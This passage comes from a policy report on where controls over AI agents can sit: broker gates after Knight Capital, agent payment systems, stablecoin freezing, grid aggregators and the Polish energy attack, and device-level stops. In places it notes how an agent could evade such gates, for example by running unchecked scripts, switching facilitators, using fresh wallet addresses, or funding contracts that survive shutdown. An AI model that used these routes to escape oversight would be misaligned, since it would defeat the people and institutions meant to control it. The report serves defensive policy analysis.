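The rule relies on the fact that a firm can trade on the exchange only if it is a broker or a broker's client. It didn't reduce the number of clients, algorithms or connections. Clients can switch brokers, so no single broker is a chokepoint, but brokers as a group are, and the rule binds all of them. It also applies to every exchange, so clients gain nothing by looking for a laxer one. The rule applies regardless of who or what composed an order, so it already covers an AI agent that trades US shares through a broker.

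### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Requiring a gate doesn't ensure that it is in the right place. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own software. The last parts of the rule had taken effect eight months earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

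Knight's router was a program that divided a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

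In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician updated the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a check for when to stop. While processing 212 small customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved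 by more than 10%, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they should have.

Knight's customer interface, order management system and system for filling orders internally all checked orders for mistakes, but they came before the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the ones that had entered it. One control in the router did limit prices, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, as these had been.

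The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router kept trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

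Knight Capital's order router came after the checks and could create orders of its own, so those orders went unchecked. Anderson warned in 1972 of this failure, in which a program is exempt from the check. A gate on an AI agent's requests has the same gap if the agent can run scripts, because a script can take actions that the gate doesn't check.

The missing check was also simple. A router should stop buying once it has bought as many shares as the customer ordered. Applying this rule takes no financial judgement, and the code would probably be short enough to verify formally. Power Peg once had such a check built in, but lost it when somebody reorganised the code. A check in a separate program between the router and the exchange would have kept working.

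Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were good enough. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The loss was far larger than the penalty, so Knight had already had a strong financial reason, as well as a legal duty, to make the gate work, and had still failed to do so.

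### Paying by card through an agent

Public tools that let an agent make payments have multiplied about as fast as agent tools in general. Stein found that the number of MCP servers with a payment tool grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The model that identified these servers agreed with human reviewers 83% of the time. Many of the new tools pay in cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because cryptocurrency payments have less oversight than ordinary ones and are harder to reverse. How much the growth in payment tools matters depends on what happens between an agent's decision to pay and the arrival of the money.

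Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from tiny payments between programs, such as a fraction of a dollar for a database query. Cards suit the first kind, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes for it that follow broadly similar steps.

The user first registers a card with the agent. The bank that issued the card confirms the user's identity, and the card network creates a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. The bank can refuse at this point, and the user can set spending limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it identifies itself to the merchant and presents the token. The merchant can refuse the agent or send the payment request through its own bank and the card network to the user's bank. Either bank or the card network can decline it. The user's bank usually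 has the most information, because it knows the user's balance and spending history.

Several parties can stop a card payment, and it can also be undone after the purchase. If the user disputes it, the bank can take the money back from the merchant in a "chargeback". In Business Standard's *Need one common standard on AI regulation*, a Mastercard executive says the company also wants to record what the user authorised, so that it can work out afterwards who was at fault.

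It may be difficult to decide who is liable for an agent's mistaken purchase, or to reverse the payment. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings* describes a panel in November 2026 at which the moderator asked who pays if an agent books a flight from the wrong airport. Mastercard's Asia-Pacific president said that the merchant is generally liable for online purchases, but that agents may eventually have to accept some liability. Visa points out that chargeback rules assume one clear order, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment when agents are paying other agents thousands of times an hour.

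### Google's signed mandates

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 gives the businesses involved in a payment a signed record of what the user allowed. The payment itself then goes by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the merchant signs to confirm the contents and price, and the user signs the final basket. The user can refuse by not signing. If the user won't be present, they sign a mandate in advance, which might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 before Friday. The agent later presents this mandate with its chosen basket, and the merchant or the payment company can compare the two and refuse the purchase if they don't match. Whether anyone can reverse the payment depends on how the money moved. For example, a card payment can still be reversed through a chargeback.

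The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the German central bank's monthly report, expects most agents to work within preset limits like these, and compares them to the mandate a customer signs for direct debits. A mandate is quite close to the written rule that a formal gate enforces. A program can check a price, a date or a merchant's name exactly, but not whether the tickets are good value or whether the agent chose them because of a malicious instruction on a web page. The comparison holds only if the agent can't use the user's signing key, since an agent that could sign for the user could write its own mandate.

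In 2026, Mastercard and Google developed a related framework called Verifiable Intent, which sends the user's original instructions through the payment network with the transaction. Its stated purpose is to assign liability afterwards, but a bank that receives the instructions in time could also use them to decide whether to approve the payment.

### A payment inside a web request

Coinbase and Cloudflare developed the x402 protocol for tiny payments and launched it in May 2025. It uses stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Many computers together maintain a ledger, called a blockchain, that records who owns the tokens.

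*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how an agent pays a website. The agent requests something, such as a piece of data, and the site replies with a price and the web's long-unused error code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats its request. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, sends it to the blockchain and pays the processing fee. The tokens move, and the site supplies what the agent asked for.

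If the owner has set limits, the owner's wallet software can refuse a payment before the agent signs it. The seller can decline the sale, and the facilitator can decline to process the payment. Once the transfer is on the blockchain, nobody can reverse it, although the seller could send a refund. Hodge notes that no person approves the payment at any stage, so the process has no step for controls that depend on human approval, such as a confirmation screen or a review queue. The payments are also too small to trigger most limits on value.

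Facilitators can't reliably block an agent's payments, even though one of them handles most of the payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain with most of the x402 activity in the study, and no official register of them. An agent that one facilitator refuses can use another. Anyone who pays the fee, including the agent, can also submit a signed authorisation to the blockchain without a facilitator.

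### How much agents actually spend

Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 transactions made on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They were worth $52.7 million in total, about a ninth of what Knight lost in one morning.

Agents made few of these payments. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A blockchain record can't show whether an agent or an ordinary script made a payment, so Hodge used a loose test and a strict one. About $1.9 million (7.5%) of the remaining value passed the loose test, and about $150,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one. Both tests assume that agents pay varying amounts, so they would miss an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day.

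Ling and colleagues explain that the number of transactions is misleading because facilitators pay the processing fees, so a company can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. They traced the money behind 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. At least 21% of the payments, with 54% of the value, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% of the payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. They calculated that anyone could have reproduced all the payments for about $356,000 in fees.

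The estimate of genuine trade has wide bounds. About $188,000 demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and up to $20.3 million may have been genuine. The catalogue is also a poor guide to activity. It listed 25,163 items for sale on Base, but these led to only 811 separate recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Other reported totals also fall when checked. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on blockchains, and $1.6 million without circular payments. a16z crypto invests in this industry, so it had little reason to understate the total. Visa's figure, which also excludes test and circular payments, is $15.0 million from x402's launch to 21 April 2026. A rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Visa's totals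 imply an average payment of about 14 cents on x402 and 22 cents on the rival protocol, although Visa says the average on both is a fraction of a cent.

Card purchases by agents leave no public record, so outsiders can't measure them in this way. The Bundesbank judged in September 2026 that agent payments of all kinds had only a small market share and were mostly at an early stage. The number of payment tools has therefore grown much faster than their demonstrated use. Use could rise quickly, since an agent needs only permission and a funded account to start using the tools.

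### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Because a stablecoin is a program, its issuer can build controls into the money. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, its first federal law on stablecoins. The law requires issuers to have the technical ability to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens, and to use it when a court or other authority lawfully orders them to.

USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, already works this way, and Hodge found that it accounted for 99.6% of the value moved through x402. Before every transfer, the program that records who owns USDC checks the sender and recipient against Circle's list of blocked addresses. An agent that changes its wallet, facilitator or seller still faces the same check. For payments in USDC, this is very close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for.

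The check is well placed but weak, because it stops only addresses that Circle has already blocked, and an agent can create a new address instantly for free. Freezing can stop stolen money from moving on, but it seldom prevents the first payment, since a payment takes seconds and a legal order may take days. Freezing also doesn't return the money by itself.

Instead of giving an agent full control of a wallet, its owner can use a wallet that is itself a small program on the blockchain. The program might let the agent spend up to $50 a day and pay only five named suppliers. The blockchain rejects any payment from that wallet that breaks these rules, whatever the agent's reasons. Because such a program can be short and its instructions are precise, it is one of the more realistic candidates for a formal gate. But the owner has to choose it, and it covers only the money in that wallet.

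### Contracts that nobody runs

Programmable money can also remove the control point. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and transfers money according to its code. Its developers can keep a key that lets them change or pause it. If they don't, nobody, including the developers, can change or stop the contract for as long as the blockchain runs.

The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a set of contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mix many people's deposits so that observers can't match them with withdrawals. Its developers gave up control of the main contracts in 2020. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. But Tornado Cash also accepted ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer. People kept depositing and withdrawing ether, although some of the companies that assemble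 Ethereum's blocks left out those transactions, which delayed them. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction contracts that nobody can own or change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

An agent could use contracts like these or create one that holds money and pays whoever completes a task. Switching off the agent wouldn't cancel the offer. This is less alarming for physical tasks than for digital ones, because a blockchain can't detect whether somebody has moved a box or mixed a chemical. A person or a data service has to report it, and whoever supplies the report can refuse.

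Money in such a contract also has to be withdrawn and converted into ordinary currency before most shops will accept it. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars generally have to identify their customers, so they are control points for that step, but they aren't chokepoints because some sellers accept cryptocurrency directly.

### From a payment to a physical effect

Payments matter here mainly because an agent with money can order equipment, rent laboratory time or hire people, and so gain ways to act in the physical world that nobody gave it. Most x402 purchases seem to be digital, such as data, AI services and speculative tokens. Physical goods usually cost more than a few cents and come from ordinary merchants who take cards. So for now, the purchases with the most direct physical effects mostly go through the payment channels where the most parties can refuse.

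This makes a payment gate useful beyond finance. A bank that blocks an agent's card stops it from buying from a chemical supplier, a cloud laboratory and a courier at once, without an agreement with any of them. But the bank sees very little of a purchase beyond the transfer itself and perhaps the type of business. A $300 payment to a laboratory supplier looks the same to the bank whether the order is for a school or for somebody making a toxin.

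A spending limit works well where the harm is the loss of the money, as it was for Knight, but it doesn't reliably prevent other kinds of harm. Some dangerous things are cheap, and a limit low enough to exclude them would stop the agent from doing most of its job. The supplier knows what it is selling, so the check on what the agent is buying has to happen at the supplier, with the payment gate as a second barrier.

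### What banks and central banks say

The Business Times reported in November 2026 that major US banks had blocked or restricted third-party AI agents' access to customers' accounts, and that some were changing their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Blocking works only if the bank can tell an agent from the customer whose login it uses. Changing the terms affects who bears the loss from an agent's action but doesn't prevent the action.

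Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, wants limits set before an agent acts. According to The Business Times' *Banks, wealth managers must curb AI agents' autonomy over clients' money* (2026), he advised users never to give an agent standing access to anything that would let it do damage it can't undo. By that standard, an agent could have a card with a low limit but not an open-ended supply of stablecoins.

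Central banks worry more about many agents acting at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and make a shock worse. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Breeden, one of the Bank's deputy governors, expected agents to trade in markets and to make transactions for both consumers and merchants. The Bank is also working with the AI Security Institute on Stein's count of payment tools, to get an early sign of where agents are starting to spend. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted an AI "kill switch".

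The Bundesbank sees payments by AI agents tending to concentrate on a few protocols, interfaces and platforms. This would make the payments easier to stop, because a kill switch needs a control point. The Bundesbank counts the concentration as a risk, because many of the providers are outside Europe and a fault or an attack at one would affect everyone who depends on it.

Bank runs are the hardest of these problems to gate. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond. Every withdrawal passes through the bank, which could block it. But each one may be well within its limit, in which case a gate that checks one payment at a time would approve them all. Depositors are also entitled to their money, and a bank that starts refusing withdrawals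 may frighten its other depositors into leaving.

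## An electricity grid controlled through many small devices

Thousands of devices on an electricity grid can each stay within their own limits and still cause trouble by acting together, much as depositors do in a bank run. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. Grids have always had a vast number of parts. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* cites Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who counts roughly 200 million access points, 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire. But until recently, people could change a lot of power at once from only a few places, mainly large power stations and the control rooms that directed them.

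### From a few power stations to many small sites

When electricity came from a few large power stations, operators and regulators had a short list of sites to protect. Solar panels, batteries, car chargers and heat pumps make that list much longer. Many of these devices take instructions over the internet from the manufacturer's servers or from an aggregator, a company that coordinates devices belonging to many owners.

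Kraken, a British energy software company, is a large aggregator. Its *Residential VPP hits 2GW* (2025) describes a "virtual power plant" of more than 500,000 home devices that together manage 2 gigawatts (GW) of power. The software charges cars and heats homes when electricity is cheap and plentiful, and holds back when demand is high. *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) lists the types of device Kraken can use, including cars and their chargers, home batteries, rooftop solar equipment, heat pumps, thermostats and storage heaters. Kraken's figures imply an average of about 4 kilowatts (kW) per device, a little more than an electric kettle uses.

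The half-million devices are endpoints, and Kraken's platform is a control point for them. A gate there could refuse any instruction that would change too much power at once. But the platform isn't a chokepoint if a manufacturer's servers or the owner's phone can also command the same device without going through the gate. The platform also attracts attackers, because anyone who took it over would control the whole fleet.

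These fleets are likely to become easier to assemble. Kraken says in *No coal for Christmas!* that it is helping to write common standards so that chargers, heat pumps and home batteries from different makers can work together. Such standards would do for household equipment what the Model Hardware Standard does for laboratory instruments. Kraken also claims that the clean power it manages now exceeds the capacity of Europe's largest coal plant.

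Rules based on the size of a site can miss capacity that is spread across many small sites. Suppose a security rule applies to power stations of 100 megawatts (MW) or more. It would cover a 1,000 MW station but not 25 solar farms of 40 MW each or 250,000 home devices of 4 kW each, although each group has the same total capacity as the station.

The sum gives an upper limit on what someone could do with small devices. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and switching off a charger with no car attached has no effect. Grid operators also keep power in reserve because large stations sometimes fail. Switching off a fleet as big as a power station could therefore strain the grid, but it wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout.

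US federal law defines the "bulk power system" by function as well as importance. NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of North America's main power network, quotes the definition in comments to the US Department of Energy on AI. The definition covers the transmission network and the power from generators that the network needs to stay reliable, but not facilities used in local distribution. The wires that connect home batteries and car chargers are local distribution facilities, so they are excluded however many of these devices one company controls.

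A rule could instead apply to anyone able to change more than a certain amount of power at once, whatever equipment they use. This would cover a large aggregator but not a household with one battery. It would also put the duty on the party best able to see what the whole fleet is doing.

Distribution operators, which run local grids, can already set requirements for small sites because a solar farm can't deliver power to the grid unless they connect it. Stockbrokers have similar control because they can refuse an order before it reaches an exchange. Polish distribution operators, for example, require wind and solar farms to receive the operator's commands over a restricted type of link. An attack in December 2025 tested how well this protected the farms.

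### The attack in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat-and-power plant supplying nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The attackers demanded no ransom. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that their activity matches that of a group linked to Russia.

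The attackers reached the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. These substations are normally unstaffed, so the distribution operator monitors and controls them remotely. The attackers damaged the equipment used for this. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

The attackers had enough access that they might also have interrupted generation. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have remained stable at that time even if all 30 farms had stopped. That conclusion applies to 30 farms on one winter day, and the analysis would need to be repeated for 300 farms or for a day when the grid had less power in reserve.

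The large heat-and-power plant lost some data but continued to supply its customers. After months inside its network, the attackers tried to erase files throughout it. Security software detected the attempt and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already begun. The attackers tried again later that day with a slightly altered program, which also failed, although they overwrote parts of some server disks.

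A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to a serious failure. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The plant's combined production of heat and electricity stopped. About half an hour later, staff began restoring the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network. No customers lost heat or power.

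The staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in, partly because the attackers had damaged the device they came through.

The attackers had entered through a wind farm. The distribution operator ran a private mobile network to communicate with equipment at many sites, including this farm and the heat-and-power plant. Any device on the network could contact any other, so the attackers could cross from the farm to the plant. The operator required a link that protected its commands to the farm, but its requirements didn't cover how people could manage the router that carried those commands.

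A list of routes into the heat-and-power plant would probably have left out a wind farm. Neither site was built to control the other, and the private network looked safer than the internet because outsiders couldn't reach it directly. CERT Polska says in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) that organisations in Poland commonly set up such networks this way and that, to its knowledge, so do organisations in other countries. It knows of no earlier real attack that used this route.

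The attack also shows why a count of sites can overstate the number of separate barriers. CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many facilities. If 30 farms share a password, someone who learns it at one farm can try it at the other 29. An attacker may therefore not have to do much more work as a grid adds small generators.

AI played almost no reported part in the attacks. The investigators think a language model probably wrote one function of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company, and that function ran more slowly than a simpler method would have. They report no AI in the attacks on the power sites, and nothing suggests that an AI system chose the targets or directed the operation. Parts of the damage were automated, which ordinary scripts can do without AI.

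An AI agent with the same skill and access could have used the same connections as the attackers. Their commands would not have passed through a gate on the plant's own AI system, if the plant had one. CERT Polska recommends stopping devices on a private network from contacting one another unless they need to, allowing only listed connections into the plant, and trusting the private network no more than the internet.

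### How far AI already gives the commands

Most AI in control rooms makes forecasts or gives advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that electricity companies use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit have limited its wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

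*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for human operators. China Daily (2025) describes a similar system in China called Qihang, the "virtual chief dispatcher" of a State Grid company in Jiaxing. Hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025, a human dispatcher used Qihang to help deal with a fault that had tripped part of the network.

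An expert named Gao told Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, that operators can't make full use of AI for dispatch on a grid where reliability comes first, and that in China AI mostly assists people with the task. Gao also said that current legislation can't assign responsibility for the AI tools' mistakes. That gives a grid company a good reason to keep a person in charge even where the software performs well.

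State Grid's subsidiary in Zhejiang province has gone further by piloting reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results, to improve regulation of one county's grid (Xinhua Silk Road, *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation*, 2026). A pilot in one county is still far from AI dispatching a national grid.

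Software already issues commands to devices at the edges of the grid. Kraken's platform schedules home devices automatically, without anyone at the company approving each change to a car charger. Kraken calls the platform "AI-powered", which can mean anything from a learned model to conventional scheduling software. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* discusses two other uses that have begun in recent years: adjusting heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and moving electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by waiting until evening to start a washing machine.

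The clearest cases of AI in direct control come from industrial plants. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, a similar system now routinely runs a section that had been difficult to automate, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

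Both accounts come from the vendor, which has an interest in making the systems sound successful. They are still good evidence that AI can directly control industrial equipment, because they name the plants and the processes. But each system has a narrow job, and an agent that learned to adjust valves in a gas plant can't browse the web or hire somebody. None of these deployments puts a general-purpose language model in charge of a grid or a plant.

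Local grids may be the next to use general agents. POWER reports that the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems. Yang, of the South China Morning Post, reports that China's State Grid has set aside 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion) for AI-enabled robots in 2026, for jobs such as inspecting substations and maintaining high-voltage lines.

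More AI doesn't always make a grid run better. RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. But in thousands of separate simulations, the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators adopted AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the results.

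### What CISA and its partners advise

On 3 December 2025, less than four weeks before the Polish attack, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies led the work. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary and applies to power grids, water systems, factories and similar sites.

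The agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They are less concerned about AI whose recommendations pass through an existing approval process. When AI acts directly, a problem can become serious before an operator notices, so the agencies want systems to require human intervention at certain points, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

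CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't simply use that connection to reach the plant. This works well for forecasting and maintenance advice, but AI that issues commands needs some way back in. The design is therefore much less useful to an aggregator, which sends instructions to equipment at other people's homes.

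The third element is fallback. Owners should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they do so. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The smaller Polish plant recovered quickly because its staff had backups and could use them. Staff who had lost such skills would be unable to carry out a fallback plan.

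The agencies also want records that distinguish an AI system's actions from those of people and other software. Comments by Wilden's expert suggest that most utilities are far from having such records. Without them, investigators of a future stoppage might not know whether to look for a faulty model, an attacker or a contractor.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA suggests that buyers demand to know which AI features a product contains, ask whether it can run without a constant connection, and keep the ability to turn the AI features off. A household buying one heat pump can't put these terms in a contract the way a large utility can, so for home devices this protection depends on the manufacturer or on a law.

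Human approval is also hard to apply to large fleets. If an aggregator adjusted half a million devices four times a day and a person spent five seconds on each change, checking them would take nearly 2,800 hours every day. A person could instead approve the plan for the whole fleet, or the maximum amount of power the software may move within a minute. A formal gate could then enforce that limit.

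### Stops that respond to the physical state

Some protections respond to physical conditions rather than commands, so they work the same way whether a command came from an engineer, an AI agent or an attacker. A safety instrumented system uses sensors and controllers to detect a dangerous condition, such as too much pressure in a boiler, and shut the process down. A mechanical interlock uses physical parts, such as a latch that keeps a machine's guard closed while the blade is turning.

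This gives them an advantage over gates on decisions as the number of routes grows. Suppose a boiler accepts commands from a control room, and its owner later adds a phone app and an AI agent. A gate in the control room now covers only one of the three routes. A valve that opens when the pressure is too high prevents bursting whichever route a command takes, because any command that could burst the boiler has to raise its pressure first.

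Such stops also fit Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. They do one small job, so engineers can test them thoroughly. CISA classes some safety instrumented systems with automation that follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. At Fadhili, Yokogawa connected its AI agents to the plant's existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. The agents could then make mistakes, but within limits that did not depend on anyone trusting them.

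Software can still disable a safety stop that it can reach. Electrical substations have protection relays, which detect faults and cut off the affected part of the network. In Poland, the attackers disabled relays in two cases. CERT Polska says that following the manufacturer's recommendations would have closed the account they used. A purely mechanical stop has no account to use, so anyone removing it generally has to go to the machine. Stops that rely on software are weaker, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption.

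Sometimes an attacker wants to stop a machine. When the controllers at the smaller Polish plant halted the turbine, they did no reported physical damage, and a safety system that shuts down a dangerous process would also have left the turbine halted. Interlocks are good at preventing explosions, fires and crushed hands, but keeping a town warm in a snowstorm takes spare equipment, backups and staff who know how to restart the plant.

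A stop on one device also can't detect what the others are doing. If 500,000 car chargers start at once, demand on the grid may suddenly rise by 2 GW even though each charger is cool, correctly wired and well within its own limits. One answer is to build a random delay into each charger. If the delays spread the starts evenly over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 200 MW a minute, giving power stations time to respond. The delay would work whether the command came from the aggregator, the manufacturer or an intruder, provided that none of them could switch it off remotely. It would also slow the chargers' response when the grid needed help quickly, so an aggregator paid for fast responses would have a reason to ask for an exemption.

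## Controls built into copiers, drones and 3D printers

A random delay in a car charger protects the grid only if manufacturers build it in and nobody removes it. Copiers, drones and 3D printers show what happens to controls like this once a device reaches the mass market. Many colour copiers and image programs have checked for banknotes for more than two decades. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built in flight restrictions and then replaced them with warnings. Several US states have considered requiring 3D printers to check for gun parts, and two have passed laws that could lead to such checks.

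### Banknotes that carry their own mark

Central banks began to worry about colour copiers around 1990. According to Currency News, their response began with a study group set up in the early 1990s by the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies. Home computers and scanners then made copying cheaper. In May 2000, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the G10 governors authorised work on a way to deter people from counterfeiting with computers. The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System, introduced in 2004.

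The system relies on software that detects a digital watermark, from the company Digimarc, in the banknote's artwork. Equipment with this software stops any attempt to reproduce the note and alerts the user. Many notes also carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that some colour copiers detect. Central banks have published little about this pattern. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified it in 2002 after a copier wouldn't reproduce a banknote.

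Banknotes are unusually easy to recognise because the central banks that want to prevent copying also design them. The detector doesn't have to judge whether a picture looks like money or what the user plans to do with it. Manufacturers can deal with the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which has 36 members according to its *About CBCDG*, instead of negotiating with each central bank.

Colour copiers are also difficult to build, and a small number of companies made most of them, so there were few manufacturers to persuade. Several leading hardware and software companies adopted the system voluntarily. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that it works with manufacturers to avoid any noticeable effect on performance, and that the system doesn't track users. These are the central banks' own assurances, but ordinary users have little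 reason to object anyway, since they seldom need to copy a banknote.

The detector's effect on counterfeiting is much harder to establish. In Canada, the number of counterfeits found relative to genuine notes fell by roughly 90% between 2004 and 2010. Central banks introduced the Counterfeit Deterrence System in 2004, but the Bank of Canada also began issuing notes with better security features that year. It taught shop staff to check them, and police set up teams to pursue counterfeiters. Any of these could have caused much of the fall.

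The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group describes society's overall losses from counterfeiting as "generally limited", but losses might have stayed small without the detector. The detector probably does most against people who try to copy notes on equipment they already have. It doesn't stop a gang with a printing press, whereas a better-designed note helps shopkeepers reject forgeries however they were made. The detector is also easy to beat, if a January 2004 *Wired* headline, "Currency Detector Easy to Defeat", is right. The case shows that a control can last for decades in mass-market devices, but it is only weak evidence of how much harm the control prevents.

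The central banks clearly think it is worth keeping. They renewed Digimarc's contract two years early, and it now runs to the end of 2029.

### Why DJI dropped its no-fly zones

DJI's geofencing system, GEO, compares a drone's satellite navigation position with a map of restricted areas. According to Notebookcheck, GEO used to prevent pilots from flying near airports, military areas and important government sites such as the White House. This rule was about as easy to automate as the banknote check, because the system only had to determine whether the drone's position was inside a mapped zone.

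DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would use official data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead of DJI's own maps. The old no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who enters one gets a warning but can bypass it (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025). The same change had applied in the UK and several EU countries since January 2024, according to Newsshooter.

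DJI says GEO was always a tool for education rather than enforcement, and that the change gives control back to operators. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped drones from flying. DJI's claim that the change fits the FAA's principles is more convincing, since those principles make the operator responsible for a safe and legal flight. US rules didn't require manufacturers to block flights, so DJI could drop the restriction without permission. Pilots still need FAA authorisation to fly in the zones.

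The block also inconvenienced legitimate users, because a pilot with official permission to fly near an airport still had to get DJI to unlock the drone. DJI says the update fits the aims of Remote ID, an FAA rule that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Remote ID can help the authorities find a pilot who breaks the rules, but it doesn't keep the drone away from a runway.

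The Droning Company questioned whether pilots could be trusted with this responsibility after an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the US change, so the new warnings didn't cause it. The old system was still in place and failed to prevent it. Judging the change fairly would require figures on flights into restricted areas before and after it.

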